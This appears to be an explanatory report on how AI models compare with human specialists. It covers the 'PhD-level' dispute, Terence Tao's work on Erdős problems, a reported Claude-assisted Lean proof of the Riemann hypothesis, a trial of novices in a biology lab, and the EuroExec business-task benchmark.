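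A model may beat specialists even in one of its weaker fields. SecureBio designed its virology questions around knowledge that rarely reaches textbooks, yet o3 outscored 94% of the virologists in their own subareas. In thalassaemia counselling, the models knew the textbook material well but still fell short of senior counsellors. The amount written about a subject is therefore only a rough guide to where a model will do worse than a specialist.

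## Whether broad knowledge carries over to research and practice

Most tests so far use questions with known answers. Researchers and professionals also have to decide what matters, carry out a plan and keep going when the usual methods fail. A model with broad knowledge might still do these things badly, and much of the argument over whether models should be called "PhD-level" comes from that possibility.

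### The dispute over "PhD-level"

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it compared using the model to chatting with "a helpful friend with PhD‑level intelligence". The comparison appears in a passage of *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) about the model's tone and its use of fewer emojis. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, made a much broader claim at a briefing. According to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*, he said that GPT-3 had felt like a high school student and GPT-4 like a college student, but GPT-5 felt like "an expert in any topic, like a PhD-level expert".

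OpenAI itself reported a more modest result from its internal test of knowledge work in over 40 occupations, where GPT-5 was as good as experts or better in roughly half of cases. Two equally good experts would each match or beat the other at least half the time, so this result puts GPT-5 at or slightly below the level of the experts in the test.

A month later, Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival company Google DeepMind, called the label "a nonsense" in an interview transcribed in The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025). He said of current systems, "They're not PhD intelligences," though he accepted that some of their abilities reach PhD level. He pointed out that chatbots can still make simple mistakes in high school maths and counting, depending on how the user words the question. He also thought they could not propose new hypotheses or keep learning after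 training.

Altman was describing how good a model's answers are on each topic, and Hassabis how reliably it performs on every kind of task, including easy ones. Both could be right about the same model. Hassabis was applying a standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human mental abilities. No individual would meet that standard if it required PhD-level work in every field. A virologist without PhD-level knowledge of contract law can still count, though, and people who trust an expert assume that someone who can do the hard parts of a job can also do the easy ones. Calling a model "PhD-level" encourages people to assume the same about it, which is much less safe.

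Hassabis's objection is about the models of 2025, when he thought AGI was five to ten years away. In an interview at Stanford published in June 2026 (McDowell, 2026), he expected it around 2030, give or take a year.

### Breadth and depth in mathematics

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, has proposed a division of labour between models and specialists. "They excel at breadth, and humans excel at depth," he said in a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Terence Tao*). Breadth here means the ability to try many methods on many problems, not equal accuracy across fields. Mathematicians need depth when the known methods run out. Tao said that in papers for the top journals, existing methods typically handle about 80% of the problem, and mathematicians have to invent something for the rest.

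His main evidence came from the Erdős problems, some 1,100 questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed. By March, mathematicians had solved about 50 of them with help from AI, and about 600 were still open. Almost all of the 50 had practically no literature. Erdős had mentioned them once or twice, and perhaps a few people had tried them casually. The solutions typically combined an obscure technique with another published result.

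The invented field with ten subareas shows why this kind of breadth could matter more in research than on a test. Suppose a problem requires a technique from one subarea and a result from another. Ten subareas form 45 pairs, and two specialists working together cover only one. If specialists use their own subarea's material correctly 70% of the time, the right two will solve 49% of such problems (0.7 × 0.7). The model, at 55% in every subarea, will solve about 30%, but it can try all 45 pairs. The two specialists first have to find each other, and they probably never will if nobody is working on the problem.

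The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* reports that the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt credited GPT-5 with solving an open problem in algebraic geometry by using techniques from a different area of the subject instead of the usual ones. Peer review was still pending at the time.

Tao warned that such successes can mislead. He told Patel that in systematic studies an AI tool solves any given problem perhaps 1% or 2% of the time, and people hear about the successes. But the chance can't be the same for every problem. Tao knew of three attempts to run leading models on all the Erdős problems, and after an initial month of successes, AI alone had solved no more. If each of 600 open problems had an independent 1% chance of being solved, one such attempt would solve about six on average, and the chance of solving none would be only about 0.2%. The models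 had evidently solved most of the problems within their reach. Tao compared them to machines that can jump two metres in a dark mountain range. They reach the top of the lowest walls, but they can't grab a handhold partway up a cliff and keep climbing.

There is no human baseline to show whether a success rate of 1% or 2% is low. The list contains only problems that people have not solved, so it is in effect screened against people, as Humanity's Last Exam was screened against models. Specialists who spent a day on each neglected problem might solve more than 2% of them, or fewer. Tao noted that mathematicians have done few large experiments of this kind. An experiment that gave the same neglected problems to models, specialists in the relevant subarea and other mathematicians would test both halves of his claim.

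Tao's own work had changed in line with his view. He estimated that his current papers would take him five times as long to write without AI, because they now contain many more plots, calculations and references. But he still solved the hardest part with pen and paper, and a paper like those he wrote in 2020 would take nearly as long with AI as it did then. *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (Nicholson, 2026), published on OpenAI's website, summarises a talk from the same month in which Tao described models as useful assistants but not peers.

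Some mathematicians are broad too. Tao considers himself one of them, and he learns new areas from collaborators in those fields. When he was younger, he would understand a clever argument but be unable to reconstruct it six months later, so he began writing such arguments down on his blog. This is only his recollection, but it matches the idea that people lose knowledge they don't use, even when they are unusually good at acquiring it.

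In *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, an essay from that month, Klowden and Tao (2026) described how uneven models are within mathematics, which is close to Hassabis's complaint. A model may produce the claim that all odd numbers are prime, a kind of mistake that mathematicians unlearn early in their training, and yet solve a complex problem more accurately than human experts.

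Klowden and Tao also explain why it is hard to judge a model's depth from its writing. A weak proof by a person usually has a bad "smell", their term for superficial signs that make an experienced reader suspicious before finding the error. A model's proof can look flawless and still contain a fatal mistake. They thought that deep conjectures were still out of reach for a model working alone, but that models might well greatly help mathematicians with such problems in the near future.

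### The Riemann hypothesis

Eight months later, a model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture in mathematics, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis is that the zeta function, the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … extended to complex numbers s, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points where the real part of s is 1/2. It implies that the prime numbers are spread out about as regularly as mathematicians had long believed.

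Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

The checking was unusually fast and thorough. A day later, the communities around Lean and its theorem library, Mathlib, certified the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several independent checking programs had accepted it.

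The checkers also compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis, because a valid proof may not prove the intended statement. The two matched, according to *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), a Chinese-language news report from unwire.hk. The report adds that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology separately confirmed that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

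Not all of AI's recent mathematics has been checked this way. Tao mentioned an Erdős proof that came with 3,000 lines of code to verify it, but Schmitt's result was awaiting review when The Decoder reported it. On the day he released the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Understanding AI describes it as stronger than the solution OpenAI had released in September. The certificate for the Riemann proof does not cover either of these results.

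The Riemann proof is strong evidence against a simple division in which models supply breadth and humans supply depth. In the March interview, Tao said mathematicians were fairly sure the problem would require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. He could imagine people with extremely powerful AI tools solving a problem of this kind, and that is roughly what happened. But the model seems to have done more of the deep work than his division of labour would suggest. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said that he steered the project towards a promising approach and that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

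Alpöge was particularly open about this limit, acknowledging that he had not mastered some of the mathematics in the proof, notably higher-rank automorphic forms, a type of highly symmetrical function, as International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports. Mint quotes him telling the public that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". A model could work in the neighbouring field he did not fully know, so he was able to complete the proof. This is the clearest case here of a model making up for the limits of a specialist's knowledge in research.

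The computer checks establish whether the proof is correct, but not who contributed what. The account of who did what comes from Alpöge, whose employer makes Claude and went public the same week. The proof is also a single success. Tao had predicted in March that an AI might get lucky on some prestigious problem and receive a lot of publicity, and that people who then tried the same tools on their own favourite problems would again succeed only 1% or 2% of the time. Estimating the success rate would require a list of the hard problems on which Anthropic's models had failed.

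Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, may have got as far. Understanding AI reports that he had shown other mathematicians his own proof months earlier, and that they are still working through his 900-page draft. If the proof is correct, the part of Tao's claim about humans will be as plausible as before.

According to International Business Times, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human fully understands the new proof, so no one yet knows it as a specialist normally knows a subject. A Lean proof makes that understanding easier to gain, because mathematicians can study each step separately. Proving a conjecture from 1859 is also different from coming up with one, which is the ability Hassabis considered missing.

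### Novices in a biology laboratory

Mathematics may suit models unusually well. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis would not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. Laboratory work, by contrast, requires more than knowing what to do.

The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked alone on five tasks, such as using a pipette accurately and keeping human cells alive. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions for reaching them. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without language models and 77 to use both the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

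The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Five people without models (6.6%) and four with them (5.2%) did so. The trial was too small to show whether the models helped. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have done anything from cutting the chance of success by about three quarters to more than doubling it. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

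Results on smaller steps give some evidence that models help. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also did better on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. The researchers then combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

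These results mostly concern hands-on skill rather than knowledge. A person can read correct instructions for handling cells and still contaminate them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video shows the hand movements.

The models also had gaps in their knowledge. In molecular cloning, they often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. People with models ordered their first materials sooner, but were no more likely to order the right ones. A better model might have helped more, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

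The trial included no experts, so it does not compare models with specialists. A virologist might have completed the sequence easily, or might also have struggled in an unfamiliar laboratory with no protocol and no colleagues to ask. The trial also does not measure how much performance falls outside a specialty. Half of the participants studied biological subjects, and prior experience of biology did not significantly predict success in cell culture. But nearly all of them had so little experience that this result provides almost no evidence about trained biologists who move to a neighbouring field. A trial of virologists, other biologists and novices, with and without current models in each group, would be much more informative.

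### Business decisions

Professional work often has no proof to check or experiment to run, so other professionals have to judge the result. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 413 tasks written by 47 specialists in finance, marketing, business and product management. The specialists based the tasks on real European cases from their own careers and wrote a checklist for each task of 5 to 10 points that a good answer should cover.

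Two specialists marked every answer without knowing its source. They rated it from 1 to 5 on each of five qualities, such as reasoning and fit with local rules, and scored it against the checklist. An answer counted as solving the task if its average rating was at least 3 and it covered at least 60% of the checklist. For 33 of the tasks, the authors also wrote an ideal answer, which other specialists marked in the same way.

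| Who answered | Solved, all 413 tasks | Solved, the 33 tasks | Average rating, the 33 tasks | Checklist covered, the 33 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Not tested | 92.4% | 4.33 | 94.9% |
| Fable 5 | 56.9% | 39.4% | 4.04 | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 33.3% | 3.80 | 51.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 21.2% | 3.62 | 46.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 24.2% | 3.50 | 45.3% |

Arnal and colleagues at the company Sovrano AI compare the experts' 92.4% with the best model's 56.9%, but these figures come from different sets of tasks. On the 33 tasks that both answered, the gap is wider, at 53 points.

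Unlike SecureBio's virologists, however, the experts had written the questions they answered and knew what was on the checklist, which gave them a large advantage. Most of the gap in solved tasks comes from the checklist, where the experts led Fable 5 by 40 points. Their average rating was only 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale.

One task suggests how much a checklist can depend on its author. The chief executive of a German grocery chain wants a one-page memo recommending one of three plans for growth, two of which involve a full expansion into Italy. The checklist includes the political risk of job cuts and a comparison of labour costs with and without entering Italy, neither of which is requested in the question. A model recommended one plan, gave figures and explained why it rejected the others, but the two markers gave it 2 and 1.5 points out of 8. They also disagreed about the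 answer's fit with the local market, rating it 4 and 1. Across the test, the correlation between two markers' average ratings was only 0.29, so another experienced manager might well have written a different checklist.

Task selection also worked against the models. Authors had to rewrite each question or its checklist until Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, covered no more than 60% of the checklist's points. This took about 30 attempts on average. Authors could pass this filter by making the problem harder or by adding points that a reader would not guess.

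The experts' answers were probably still better. When the markers ranked all the answers to a task, they put the expert's first 74% of the time. Marking the checklist may have influenced these rankings, but it is unlikely to explain such a large preference.

*EuroExec* therefore provides evidence mainly about depth and professional judgement. Its human baseline is even narrower than a matched one, because the experts answered questions about cases from their own careers. It provides less evidence about breadth, although the models ranked in much the same order in all four fields. The main exception was GPT-5.5, which did relatively badly in finance, the field where GPT-5.4 had stood out on *XpertBench*. GPT-5.4's lead may have come more from the particular tasks than from any lasting strength in finance.

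Arnal and colleagues' 47 specialists could also supply the missing human comparison. A second finance specialist and a marketing specialist could each answer every finance task without seeing the checklist. The finance specialist's score would be a fair baseline for the models, and the difference between the two specialists' scores would measure how much professional judgement declines in a neighbouring field.
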